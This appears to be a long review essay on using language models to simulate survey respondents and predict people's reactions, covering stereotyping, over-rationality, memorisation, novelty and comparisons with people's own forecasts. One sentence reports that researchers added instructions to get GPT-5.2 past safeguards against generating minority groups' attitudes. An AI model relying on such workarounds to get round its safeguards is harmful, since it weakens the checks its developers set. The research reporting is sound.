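People don't always hold the views typical of their political group. A conservative may want to legalise marijuana, and a liberal may support the death penalty. A model given only the label "conservative" has little basis for predicting such exceptions, so it tends to give the conservative answer to every question.

Researchers measure how closely attitudes on different issues are related by finding the single score per person that accounts for the most variation in everyone's answers. If that score accounts for nearly all the variation, you can predict where people stand on other issues from where they stand on one. In Park and colleagues' data, the best single score accounted for 14% of the variation in people's answers but 43% of the variation in simulations based on demographics. The simulated attitudes were also more than twice as closely related to ideology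 as the real ones.

A party looking for voters who disagree with their own side on one issue would find too few of them in such a simulation. It would also overestimate how polarised the country is, even if the simulation favoured neither side. Park and colleagues found almost no political lean in their simulations. Those based on demographics were 0.03 standard deviations too liberal, and those based on interviews and surveys were 0.01 too conservative.

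The Columbia team also found other biases, which it calls ideological, in the content of the twins' answers. The twins were more likely than people to say that others are fair and trustworthy, and that they would pay more taxes to improve health care. They also gave answers that were more accepting of algorithms that help to hire staff, and rated targeted online advertising as less intrusive. A technology company that used twins to predict whether customers would mind such advertising might therefore underestimate their objections.

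### Too rational

Models can answer far more factual questions than most people, and they often fail to simulate ignorance and mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins, which are models set up to imitate specific people, tended to answer factual questions perfectly when their human counterparts did not. The twins also failed to reproduce two well-known quirks of consumer choice. People tend to favour the middle option in a range, and adding a slightly worse version of a product makes them more likely to choose the better version.

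How well known an experiment is seems to affect whether the twins reproduce its result. People often stick with an option that has been preselected for them, which is called the default effect. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic experiment but none in a new one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned about the classic experiment from its training text. If so, a simulation can show a human bias without being able to predict which new situations will produce it in people.

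### How much detail helps

Park and colleagues measured eight distortions in two kinds of simulations, some based on demographics and others on interviews and survey answers. The last column shows the share of the gap between the demographic simulations and real people that the extra information closed.

| Distortion | Demographics | Interviews and surveys | People | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
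| Error in average answers (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 50% |
| Spread of answers relative to people's | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 | 57% |
| Mismatch in how answers spread over the options (steps on the scale) | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 | 49% |
| Average correlation between pairs of questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 60% |
| Variation captured by a single score | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 64% |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 60% |
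| Size of treatment effects relative to people's | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 | 46% |
| Leaning towards the most profitable choice in games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 | −4% |

The median is 53.5%, so interviews and surveys removed about half of a typical distortion. The remaining distortion could still be serious. For example, treatment effects were almost five times too large, although that figure is imprecise because it comes from only five experiments. The extra information did not make the simulations' choices in the money games less calculating.

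Fine-tuning Qwen on other participants' answers closed a median of 69.3% of the gaps when the model had interviews and survey answers, but it closed only 28% when the model had demographics alone. In the games, the model went from choosing too selfishly to contributing too much after fine-tuning.

A newer model doesn't necessarily produce less distortion. GPT-4o is much older than Opus 5.5, which produced the figures in the table, yet it showed little under-dispersion when it had only demographics, though it was less accurate about individuals.

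### Whose answers are hardest to predict?

The Columbia team lists five distortions: too little difference between individuals, stereotyping, ideological bias, excessive rationality, and representation bias, which means that twins are more accurate for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each twin's accuracy from the person's demographics, then varied one trait at a time. Accuracy tended to be higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance.

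Ratto found a similar pattern for whole groups. Across all questions, models were less accurate about people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and about racial and ethnic minorities.

Some of these gaps may exist because certain groups answer less consistently, which would make them harder to predict by any method. Park and colleagues could check this because their participants answered everything twice. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups.

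| | Demographic simulation | Interviews and surveys | People's own consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 6.9 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Income | 3.7 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Political ideology | 7.9 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

With detailed information about each person, the gaps in accuracy between groups were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency. This suggests that much of the disadvantage in demographic simulations comes from having so little information about each person. It doesn't prove this, because the groups that were predicted least accurately may not be the groups that were least consistent, even if the gaps are the same size. Detailed information also widened some gaps. The gap by religious attendance grew from 2.7 to 3.9 points, and the gap by race grew by 1.8 points when the simulations used interviews alone.

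### Where the errors come from

Language models learn mostly from published text, and some groups publish much more than others. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) argue in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* that what a model learns about a group may also come largely from outsiders. Most text doesn't state its author's identity, so a model prompted to answer as a blind person may draw on what sighted people write about blindness. The model would then misportray the group by giving an outsider's impression instead of the group's own view.

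They also argue that models flatten groups because training rewards likely answers, which pushes aside the views of minorities within each group. They found both problems in four models, using studies with 3,200 participants and 16 demographic identities. Making a model's answers more varied would reduce flattening but not fix misportrayal, because the answers would still reflect outsiders' impressions of the group.

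Companies then train their models further on people's ratings of the answers, which can introduce the raters' views. A 2023 study by Santurkar and colleagues, summarised in *AI-generated survey data*, found that this training moved models away from the views of moderate, lower-income internet users and towards those of liberal, educated, high-income and non-religious people, who resembled the raters. One of these models, text-davinci-003, gave a single answer a probability above 99% on most questions, so groups simulated with it would be nearly unanimous. However, that model is long obsolete, and the near-zero political lean that Park and colleagues found suggests that simulations don't always have a liberal bias.

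Safety training may also affect these errors. Morris and Leff had to add instructions to get GPT-5.2 past safeguards against generating the attitudes of minority groups. A model trained to avoid stereotypes might portray groups as too similar, while one that has absorbed stereotypes from its training text might portray them as too different. That could help explain why studies disagree about the direction of the error, but none of these studies isolates the effect of safety training. Peng and colleagues can't tell whether the biases they found come from the original training text, the later training or the company's standing instructions to the model.

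Training can't be the whole explanation, because Park and colleagues halved most of the distortions by changing only the information in the prompt. A model given five traits has to fill in the rest, and the typical member of a group is often the best guess available. However, *Plausible but Not Valid* warns that if people publish simulated answers as real survey data, future models may learn from them. Researchers might then miss the distortions, because the "human" data they compare those models with would already contain them.

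### What this means for a user

An assistant's predictions are less accurate for some groups than for others, but the average difference is small compared with the error rate in every group. Even when given interviews and survey answers, Park and colleagues' simulations got more than a quarter of the questions wrong. A single user would not notice a gap of three points between education groups, though it matters to a government agency making millions of predictions.

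The greater risk is for people who differ from most of their own group. Suppose 80% of a religious group would object to a certain medical treatment. An assistant that predicts an objection from every member is right 80% of the time, but it is wrong about everyone who would accept the treatment, and it will be wrong about them again whenever the question comes up. An accuracy score for the whole group doesn't show that the errors all fall on the same people.

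Errors about people's circumstances can be just as harmful. Ratto found that models erased differences between groups in access to services, and warned about using simulations for health and employment counselling. An assistant that made the same mistake might predict that a patient will attend a follow-up appointment because most people would, even though the patient has no car and the nearest clinic is two hours away.

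Users can correct some of these errors by telling the assistant more about themselves, but it matters which details they share. Religion and ethnic origin are among the most sensitive things a person can disclose, and *Necessary for What?* found that models flattened or reversed differences in attitudes most sharply for these traits. A user who discloses their religion to improve a prediction may lose some privacy and make the prediction less accurate. Telling the assistant about the two-hour journey to the clinic would probably help more.

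## New situations and real behaviour

A model's training data probably includes many accounts of patients with no car and a two-hour journey to the clinic. But people often want predictions about newer situations, such as a product that isn't on sale yet or a crisis that began last week. They also usually want to know what people will do, whereas most of the tests described so far compared simulations with survey answers.

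### Four kinds of novelty

Researchers often report that a model works on "unseen" data, which can mean several things. Take a model trained on a company's staff survey about working from home. It could face four kinds of novelty:

- **A new person.** A colleague who missed the survey answers the same questions.
- **A new question.** The company asks the same staff about a four-day week.
- **A new event.** After the model's training ends, the company orders everyone back to the office and asks how they feel about it.
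- **A new kind of situation.** The company replaces all its managers with an AI system, which hardly any of the staff have experienced before.

A model may have to predict reactions for new people, new questions, new events or new kinds of situation. Success with one doesn't carry over to the next, because each removes information the model could use before. For a new colleague, the model has other staff members' answers to each question and only has to work out how this person compares with them. For a new question, it needs information about how views on one subject relate to views on another. A new event can change those relationships, and the model has no information about the event unless someone supplies it. In a new kind of situation, nobody's past answers may contain the relevant information.

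### Experiments the model hadn't seen

Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of novelty separately in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*. Their dataset, SocSci210, contains 2.9 million answers from 400,491 Americans in 210 experiments. They fine-tuned two small models on it and called them Socrates. Each training example contained a person's demographics, what they had read, the question and their answer.

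Training helped with new people. After the researchers trained a model on a tenth of the participants in each experiment, its accuracy for other people in the same experiments rose from 71% to 75%. (This is the score that gives credit for near misses.)

The table shows the results when something besides the people was new to the model. If the experiments were about vaccine leaflets, a new version would be a leaflet the model hadn't seen, with the same question about trust. A new question would be about something other than trust, and a new experiment would have nothing to do with the leaflets. "Distance" is how far the simulated answers would have to move along the scale, on average, to match the distribution of people's answers. A distance of 0.1 is a tenth of the scale.

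| New to the model | Distance before training | Distance after | Distance if all answers were equally common | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version of an experiment | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.180 | 71.0% | 74.2% |
| Question | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.165 | 71.7% | 71.7% |
| Whole experiment | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.203 | 70.3% | 69.1% |

Training Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters cut the distance by 65% for new versions but only 30% for new experiments. Adding written explanations of people's answers to the training data raised the first figure to 71% but slightly lowered the second. Part of the gain came from the model's very poor starting point, since before training it did worse than treating every answer as equally common.

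New versions are easier to predict because most treatments have small effects, so people will answer a question about trust in much the same way whichever leaflet they read. Copying the answers from the other leaflets might work nearly as well as using the model. The 71% is useful to a researcher who has tested ten leaflets and wants to screen an eleventh, but it is weak evidence that the model can predict reactions to something different.

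For entirely new experiments, the spread of answers became more realistic, but predictions for individuals got slightly worse. Kolluri and colleagues explain that these goals conflict when a model can't tell people apart. If 70% of a group would say yes, predicting yes for everyone is right 70% of the time. Predicting yes for a random 70% gives a realistic spread but is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Another training method, which trained the model to prefer a person's real answer to someone else's, raised accuracy on new experiments from 70.3% to 72.6% but improved the spread less.

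Even a weak prediction can be useful when nobody has answered a question yet. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), another version of the Columbia study, compared its twins with a standard machine-learning method that has to learn from real answers to the new question. The twins reached a correlation of roughly 0.2 without any such answers, while the machine-learning method needed answers from about 180 participants to match it.

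### When the model already knows the result

Testing a model on published experiments may measure its memory as well as its ability to predict. Suppose a model remembers the results of half the experiments in a test and correctly guesses the direction of the effect in 60% of the others. Its score is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%. On experiments too new to be in its training data, it would score 60%, and no one could tell that from the 80% alone.

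Training data can help a model predict answers even if the model doesn't recognise the experiment. If the data includes enough about a long-running survey to show the most common answers, the model will predict new respondents' answers fairly well without any information about them. Peng and colleagues point out that the two earlier studies of digital twins used known surveys and experiments that may have been in the models' training data. Their own 19 studies included unpublished and newly designed ones.

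Memory might also help to explain a pattern in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025), which tested language models on nine published experiments on business decisions. In one of them, participants decided how much stock to order before they knew the demand. People tend to order too little of a high-profit product and too much of a low-profit one. The models reproduced most of the experiments' main findings, but often not how widely people's decisions varied. A summary of an experiment usually gives the direction of an effect but not the full range of decisions, so a model that had seen only summaries would produce the same pattern. But simulated answers often vary too little even when memory can't be the reason, so the pattern doesn't prove that the models remembered the experiments.

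Fine-tuning makes it harder to tell what data a model has been trained on. Kolluri and colleagues kept 40 experiments out of their fine-tuning data, but the experiments come from a public archive, so the original models may already have been trained on text about them. That can't have helped much in this case, given how badly Llama did before fine-tuning.

### Events after the training data ends

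The clearest way to rule out a model recalling answers from its training text is to ask about something that hadn't happened when it was trained. Kozlowski and colleagues asked GPT-3, whose training text ended in October 2019, about COVID-19 policies. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that the model reproduced the differences between Democrats and Republicans in 84% of cases.

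This is impressive for a model as old as GPT-3, but the political divide predated the pandemic. Democrats were already more willing than Republicans to accept government regulation, so a model could get many of the questions right by extending that difference to masks and closures. It would do worse on an event that split people along new lines. Predicting which party will be keener on a policy is also easier than predicting how many people will support it, or whether a particular Republican will wear a mask.

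Vivalt's forecasts of economic experiments also succeeded on results that came out after training. But a new result doesn't have to involve a new kind of event. A programme that gives cash to poor families in 2026 may work much like the ones economists tested ten years earlier.

Simulated polls are most accurate on subjects that pollsters ask about very often. After four tests, Morris and colleagues concluded that these polls can reproduce the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but fail on almost everything else.

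### A model trained on choices

A model trained on enough human decisions might learn general habits of mind that apply in any situation. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) pursued this idea by fine-tuning a Llama model on more than 10 million choices that 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. They presented the result as "a foundation model of human cognition" and proposed that researchers could use it to try out experiments before running them on people.

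Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) found in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that Centaur was good at predicting a person's next choice but much worse at behaving like a person when left to run by itself. One of their tests shows how a model can do well at the first and badly at the second. A player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20% of the time. After 50 rounds, the machines swap payout rates without warning. A typical player notices after a few rounds and changes machine.

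Suppose a player picks the first machine for 55 rounds and the second for the remaining 45. A rule that predicts the player will repeat their last choice is right for 98 of the 99 choices after the first, but only because it uses the player's actual last choice each round. If the rule is used to generate all the choices after the first, it repeats the same machine for all 100 rounds.

Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted individual choices better than the Llama model it was compared with, but when it played by itself, it responded less to the swap and in some runs never changed machine. The choices to be predicted in this test came from a standard mathematical model of learning, not from real players. In a second game, which used human data, people explored more when they had more rounds left to benefit from what they learned. Centaur predicted their choices well but didn't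 show this effect in its own play.

The third test was a card-sorting task that was not in Centaur's fine-tuning data. Players have to work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. A simple model built for the task beat Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at playing like them.

The difference matters for forecasts more than one step ahead. An app that records a user's runs every day can predict tomorrow's run quite well by assuming the user will carry on as before. Someone deciding in January whether to pay for a year at a gym needs to know if they will still be going in October, and the model has to predict that without data from the months in between.

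Peng and colleagues at Columbia also tried building digital twins on Centaur and found the performance "overall not satisfactory". Centaur's skill in psychology experiments didn't transfer easily to surveys about technology or politics. The result doesn't show that training on human choices is a bad idea, because the team suggests that the cause may have been the underlying Llama model, the way they formatted the data, or questions too unlike those in Centaur's training.

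### Getting the same answer twice

Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr (2026) found that when a company doubts a simulation, getting the same results from a second run doesn't confirm them. They ran the same survey about plant-based alternatives to meat in three successive weeks, with real people and with samples simulated by ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on their research network's blog, summarises the study.

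The most basic method, which produced many respondents from a single prompt, scored 0.59 for consistency from week to week. The best method created a varied set of personas, then expanded it into a larger sample. It scored 0.86, almost the same as real people's 0.87. But the simulated samples' average agreement with the human answers was below 0.50 for nearly every method and model.

Repeating a survey with a new sample of people is a useful check because the new sample will have different chance errors. Repeating a simulation also reveals chance errors, but not the model's biases, which are the same each time. A model that overestimates how many people like lentil burgers will do so in every run.

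### From answers to actions

All of these surveys compare a simulation with what people say. Companies often care more about what people buy, and a simulation that closely matches the first may not match the second. Researchers at the toothpaste and soap maker Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs found that simulated shoppers could match real shoppers' stated intention to buy products, but they didn't compare the simulation with later purchases.

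Other simulations haven't matched even what people say about their habits. In *LLMs Misread Real Consumer Behavior*, Morris and Leff (2025) had GPT-5 simulate 1,519 American adults who had answered a Verasight survey about coffee. The personas contained only demographics, location and politics.

| | Real respondents | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Drink coffee at least once a day | 56% | 91% |
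| Never drink coffee | 17% | 0% |
| Bought coffee from Dunkin' in the past year | 47% | 92% |

The average error across all the coffee questions was 19.8 percentage points. Morris and Leff suggest that stereotypes help a model predict people's answers about politics, where party is a strong predictor, but not about coffee, where demographics are weak predictors of who drinks it.

The survey also described six imaginary autumn drinks and asked which one people would most like to buy. Four of the drinks were each chosen by between 18% and 21% of people. Of GPT-5's simulated respondents, 66% chose one drink, a pumpkin latte with toasted marshmallow, and the model's average error was 18 points. Predicting an equal share for every drink would have given an average error of less than six points.

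Telling the model about each person's coffee habits reduced the error to 11 points, a fall of 39% (Morris and Leff give 50%), but the model was still much less accurate than a prediction of equal shares. The new drinks weren't obviously harder to predict than existing habits, so novelty may not have been the main problem. Nobody in the survey bought an autumn drink, so even if the model had matched the survey perfectly, the company wouldn't have known how well the drinks would sell.

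*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (Albers, de Groot and colleagues, 2025) came closer to everyday behaviour. It used data from four earlier studies of health apps, three on quitting smoking and one on mental well-being. In one, an app determined whether smokers got feedback from a human coach. The researchers described a user to a language model, for example as someone who feels confident about preparing to quit but doesn't think it important, and said whether the user got feedback. The model predicted how much effort the user would put into the next activity and how their attitudes would change.

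Albers and colleagues used these predictions to train a program that chooses what the app should do for each user. They tested its choices in a simulation built from real users' data. The program did better than simple baselines and about as well as one trained on predictions by human raters, who saw the same descriptions. But predictions from both models and raters worked less well than real behavioural data.

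The raters were predicting strangers, so their performance doesn't tell us how well the smokers would have predicted themselves. Both the raters and the models also had very little information, sometimes just three facts about a user. The five models were modest even for 2025 (the largest was Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters), and a current model might do better. Rephrasing the prompt made a fairly large difference, and including a few real examples generally helped.

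Even this study relied partly on self-reports. In two of the four earlier studies, the outcome was users' own rating of their effort, from 0 to 10, so someone who skipped the activity but didn't want to admit it could have reported some effort.

Votes are a better test, because officials count them. In Verasight's test on 14 of the 2026 Senate races, simulated polls were less accurate than averages of real polls, but not drastically so. That is a respectable result for predicting an action, but a Senate margin is a statewide total, so it doesn't show whether the model can predict how individuals vote. The best evidence so far on individuals comes from Park and colleagues' games with real money, where a long interview with a person hardly helped the model predict what that person would do.

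### Learning from what people say

A model trained on people's answers may learn their mistakes about themselves. In Epley and Dunning's daffodil study, 83% of students predicted that they would buy a flower, and 43% did. A simulation that reproduced the students' answers perfectly would predict that 83% would buy one. Training it on more answers of the same kind wouldn't help, because the answers are wrong about what people will do.

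Pollsters have long faced this problem with turnout. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, writes that surveys measure candidate preference fairly accurately but are much worse at predicting who will vote. He argues that people predict their own behaviour badly and tend to report their aspirations. A model that has learned to answer "will you vote?" as people do will overestimate turnout for the same reason.

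Models don't have to repeat this error. Their training data also includes turnout figures, sales reports and psychology papers about the gap between intentions and behaviour. Whether their answers reflect this material may depend on the question. "You are a 20-year-old student. Will you buy a daffodil?" calls for what the student would say, and the more faithfully a model imitates the student, the more of the student's optimism it should reproduce. "How many of these students will buy a daffodil?" calls for a forecast, and a good answer would allow for that optimism. Someone who wants to predict actions should use the second question, then check the answer against what people did.

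Researchers can also train models on records of behaviour. Kolluri and colleagues mention a project by Lu and others that used 230,965 logged decisions from 3,526 online shoppers. A log of what people clicked avoids the errors they make when describing their own intentions. But such records exist only for behaviour that someone tracks, and they leave out a lot of what people would want to know when making their own decisions. For example, they can show that a customer bought a pumpkin latte, but researchers would have to ask the customer whether they enjoyed it.

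## Model forecasts against people's own forecasts

A researcher could learn the customer's reaction by asking whether they enjoyed the latte. To find out whether the customer or a model could have predicted that reaction better, the researcher would also need a forecast from each, made before the first sip.

The comparison requires a person's forecast of their own reaction to an event, a model's forecast of that same reaction, and the reaction itself. Without the person's forecast, the study shows only how well the model predicts reactions, as most tests of digital twins do. Without the model's forecast, it is an ordinary study of affective forecasting. Without the reaction, it can show that the two forecasts differ but not which was more accurate.

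No published study seems to have run this three-part test with a language model. Wang and colleagues point out that tests of digital twins mainly check whether a system can predict answers that researchers have withheld from it. Researchers have run the full test with simpler statistical methods, on people's moods and on their chances of finding a job, but the rest of the evidence is indirect.

### What a fair contest would look like

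Suppose a researcher recruits 500 people who are about to move to another city. A month before the move, each person predicts, on a scale from 0 to 100, how happy they will be three months after it. On the same day, a language model makes the same prediction for each of them. Three months after the move, people report how happy they are.

The two forecasters should start from the same point, but they can't have exactly the same information because people know things about themselves that they have never told anyone. The researcher can vary what the model gets, starting with a few facts about the person and the move, then adding a long interview, and finally adding the person's own forecast. The version with the person's forecast matters most for an assistant, since a user who wants a prediction can usually say what they expect. Short descriptions may make prediction harder for any forecaster.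 When Albers and colleagues asked people to predict the behaviour of health-app users from a few facts, some said afterwards that they would need to know more about the users to predict well.

The same model could predict people's feelings better or worse than they do themselves, depending on how they are later asked about those feelings. In the 2008 election study by Levine and colleagues, students' forecasts tracked their later feelings much more closely when the later question mentioned the election than when it was about happiness in general.

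The comparison should also include a baseline that predicts the average mover's happiness for everyone. In the dormitory study, making the same guess for everyone would have been more accurate than the forecasts of students in undesirable houses. People should report their reaction before they see the model's forecast, since it might influence them.

Some existing studies would need only a small addition to compare model forecasts with people's own. Northeastern University (2026) describes a pilot study in which 34 people with an emotional disorder rated how content, cheerful, sad and anxious they felt at that moment, five times a day for two weeks. The researchers used the ratings to train several machine-learning models to predict each person's later emotions. Asking participants at each rating how they expected to feel at the next one would provide their own forecasts.

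### Predicting this afternoon's mood

The studies of mood that did include self-forecasts compared people with a Kalman filter, a statistical method that updates a running forecast whenever a new rating arrives:

new forecast = old forecast + weight × (actual rating − old forecast)

If the filter forecast a happiness of 60, the person reported 70 and the weight is 0.3, the next forecast is 60 + 0.3 × (70 − 60) = 63. The weight depends on the person's past ratings. It is high if their changes in mood tend to last and low if their mood jumps around and settles back.

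*Affective Forecasting Accuracy Across Different Interval Lengths and Affective Valences* (Liepelt, 2025) summarises a 2024 study in which the psychologists Takano and Ehring had people repeatedly rate their feelings and forecast their next ratings, and compared these forecasts with those of a statistical filter. For forecasts an hour or more ahead, people made larger errors than the filter about both positive and negative feelings. For forecasts a minute or two ahead, they did worse than the filter only on negative feelings. One likely reason is that people expect to keep feeling the way they feel now.

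Liepelt then repeated part of the study with 30 first-year psychology students. Five times a day for two weeks, they rated their happiness, relaxation, sadness and anxiety from 0 to 100 and forecast the same feelings three and six hours ahead. This time the students and the filter did not differ significantly in accuracy. This is only weak evidence that they were equally good, because Liepelt had aimed for 68 participants and a modest difference could easily go undetected with 30. The replication is also a bachelor's thesis, so it shouldn't count for much against the original study.

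It is still striking that a formula can compete with people's own forecasts when its only input is their past ratings. A student can take into account a party that evening, which is not in the formula's data. But most days have no such event, and a person's usual mood is then a hard forecast to beat.

People seem to make good use of what they know about their plans. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, 209 people forecast their feelings for the coming week and for each next day, and another 69 forecast how they would feel about an unpleasant event each day. They could tell which days and events would make them feel better or worse than usual, and their forecasts of how good or bad they would feel were only slightly off. So on ordinary days, people's own forecasts are harder for a model to beat than the classic studies of the impact bias suggest.

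### Borrowing a stranger's reaction

People can predict how they will react to an event by asking someone who has already been through it, instead of imagining it. Psychologists call this surrogation, and its best-known test is a speed-dating experiment in *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert et al., 2009).

Time's *Your neighbor probably knows better than you do what you will like* (2009) describes a study in which women at a university each had a five-minute date with one of eight men. Beforehand, they predicted how much they would enjoy it, from 1 to 100. Some saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his age, height, hometown and favourite film, book and food. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him. Predictions based on the other woman's rating had errors 49% smaller than those based on the photograph and profile.

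The experiment was small. Time reports that 33 women took part, while Gilbert et al. give a sample of 25. Both figures could be correct if the first woman to meet each man only supplied a rating, which would leave about a dozen women making forecasts from each kind of information.

In a second experiment, 88 students wrote a story and learned that someone would use it to sort them into one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of the types, and half read only how another student had felt about getting the least flattering one. Everyone then got that type. Students who had read the other student's reaction predicted their own feelings with 63% less error.

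National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* reports that 75% of the women on the speed dates thought the profile would have helped them with the date they had just been on more than a stranger's report would. For the next date, 84% preferred the profile.

National Geographic also explains that every woman saw the other kind of information after making her forecast, so they all had the same information before the date. This was meant to make the comparison fair. But if reading that another woman had a good time makes a date more enjoyable, everyone's enjoyment would have moved towards the rating. This would inflate the accuracy of forecasts based on the rating.

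Every woman in the experiments predicted her own reaction, and only the information she was given differed, so the experiments don't compare people with another forecaster either. They do show that a stranger's report can be more useful than a description of the event, which gives reason to hope that a model trained on many such reports could help.

The average of many people's reports should predict a reaction better than one person's report. If women's enjoyment of a date with the same man varies around an average with a standard deviation of 20 points, predicting that average for every woman gives errors with a standard deviation of 20. Using one random woman's rating to predict another's adds the first woman's own deviation from the average, which raises the standard deviation of the errors to √(20² + 20²), or about 28. A model that had learned the typical reaction to an experience could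 therefore predict a user's reaction better than one other person's report does, even without any information about the user.

Gilbert describes two limits on surrogation that would also apply to such a model. Lambert, in *Pleasure by Proxy*, reports that surrogation works badly where reactions vary widely, and that the surrogate's experience has to be recent because people are poor at remembering how happy they were. Much of what people write about their holidays, jobs and marriages is from memory, so the second limit would affect a model that relies on such writing.

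In real life people usually have both a description and someone else's report. Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, tested how people use the two together. They asked 591 people, nearly all students, to imagine having kidney disease and to predict their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. Some read about dialysis, some read only that ten patients with the condition had an average happiness of 6.5, and some read both. Those who saw only the patients' rating predicted the most happiness, those who read only the description predicted the least, and those who had both came in between. Even those who saw only the rating expected to be less happy than the patients were.

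Nobody in the experiment developed kidney disease, so Walsh and Ayton could only compare the predictions with the average of those ten patients. But the result suggests that people shown a good forecast will partly set it aside in favour of what they imagine.

### Choosing between imaginary lives

A result from May 2026 looks much closer to a win for the model. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of life stories and asked, "Which life would you prefer for yourself?" Each story described a whole life in a few paragraphs, including work, family, income, and the age and cause of death. The researchers started with 28 stories and randomly varied details such as income and lifespan. They analysed 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, then gave GPT-5.4 the same pairs.

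| Predictor of a person's choice | Correlation | Matching choices |
|---|---|---|
| Another person's choice | 0.22 | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering directly | 0.33 | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 0.36 | 68% |
| The same person's choice four weeks later | 0.49 | 74% |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than a randomly chosen other person's choice did. That other person was only saying which life they would want for themselves, not making a prediction. The participants never forecast their own choices. The closest thing to a self-forecast, in the last row of the table, predicted choices better than the model did. Abdel Haq and colleagues explicitly warn against concluding that language models know our preferences better than we do.

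Much of GPT-5.4's advantage over the other person comes from being more consistent. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people choose as if at random 30% of the time and that, on average, 80% of people truly prefer the more popular story in a pair. The share who pick it is then:

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71

A predictor that always picked the more popular story in each pair would be right 71% of the time. Another person's choice is a less accurate predictor because that person may be in the minority or may have chosen at random. The researchers estimate that GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first.

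The model did this by predicting the typical American. Adding each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children to the prompt made no meaningful difference, nor did adding their answers to eight questions about things like money, risk and hardship. Predicting the typical American is little help to the 20% who actually prefer the other life.

The model's trade-offs also differed from people's in ways the match rate doesn't measure. When GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, it valued a longer life relative to income more than twice as highly as people did. When it answered directly, its valuation was closer to theirs, but it predicted their choices slightly less well. A user choosing between a well-paid job and a healthier one might therefore get different advice depending on whether the model reasoned first.

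Nobody lived any of these lives, so a choice between two stories shows how someone reacted to the stories but not which life would make them happier.

### What a video diary can reveal

Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, had seven commercial language models score people on the "Big Five" personality traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) based on the people's own words. One sample had recorded whatever came into their heads, and another had kept short daily video diaries.

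Wright and colleagues measured how well the models' scores agreed with people's ratings of themselves. They compared that agreement with established benchmarks, including how well other people's ratings usually agree with self-ratings. The University of Michigan's article on the study, *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, puts the number of people at more than 160 and suggests that AI may understand you better than your close family and friends. The article also says the study didn't test the models against friends or family.

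This comparison uses people's self-ratings as the correct answers, so it can't show that a model describes someone more accurately than they describe themselves. If the model's rating is more accurate than the person's own, the difference still counts as the model's error.

The models' scores also predicted people's daily emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had a mental health diagnosis. These predictions aren't judged against people's self-ratings, so researchers could compare how well the models' scores and the self-ratings predict the same outcomes. But according to the university's article, researchers don't yet know whether AI could outperform self-reports in predicting major outcomes such as health or career success. Predicting someone's emotions from a diary they kept over the same days would also be closer to recognising a mood than to forecasting one.

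Wright and colleagues got the strongest agreement with self-ratings by averaging the scores of all seven models. Averaging helps when forecasters make different mistakes, and a person and a model may differ more in their mistakes than two models do.

### Jobseekers and an algorithm

The best evidence on combining self-forecasts with an algorithm is *Predicting Re-Employment* (van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues, 2023), a study of 1,158 people in Germany who had recently lost their jobs. Each person gave a percentage chance of finding work within six months, and their caseworker at the employment agency answered yes or no to the same question. The third forecast came from a random forest, which pools the predictions of many decision trees. The researchers trained it on official records of people who had become unemployed a year earlier.

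Finding a job isn't purely a reaction, because it depends on employers as well as the jobseeker. But all the forecasts concern the same people and the same outcome. In the table, any forecast above 50% counts as a prediction of success. Just over 53% of the jobseekers found a job in time.

| Forecaster | Predicted to find a job | Correct predictions | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers | almost 80% | 63.0% | 7.6% |
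| Caseworkers | 53% | 59.7% | 3.6% |
| Random forest | 67% | 64.7% | 8.4% |

Jobseekers were far too optimistic, and 48% said they were certain to find work. Yet they were right almost as often as the algorithm, and the differences in accuracy weren't statistically significant. The caseworkers were right about what share of jobseekers would find work but were the worst at predicting which ones would.

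The jobseekers and the random forest made the same prediction for roughly 70% of people. When they disagreed, exactly one of them had to be right, and the accuracy figures imply that it was the random forest about 53% of the time. Always trusting the random forest over the jobseekers would therefore improve accuracy very little. It is more useful to know whether the two agreed, because when they did, they were right about 70% of the time.

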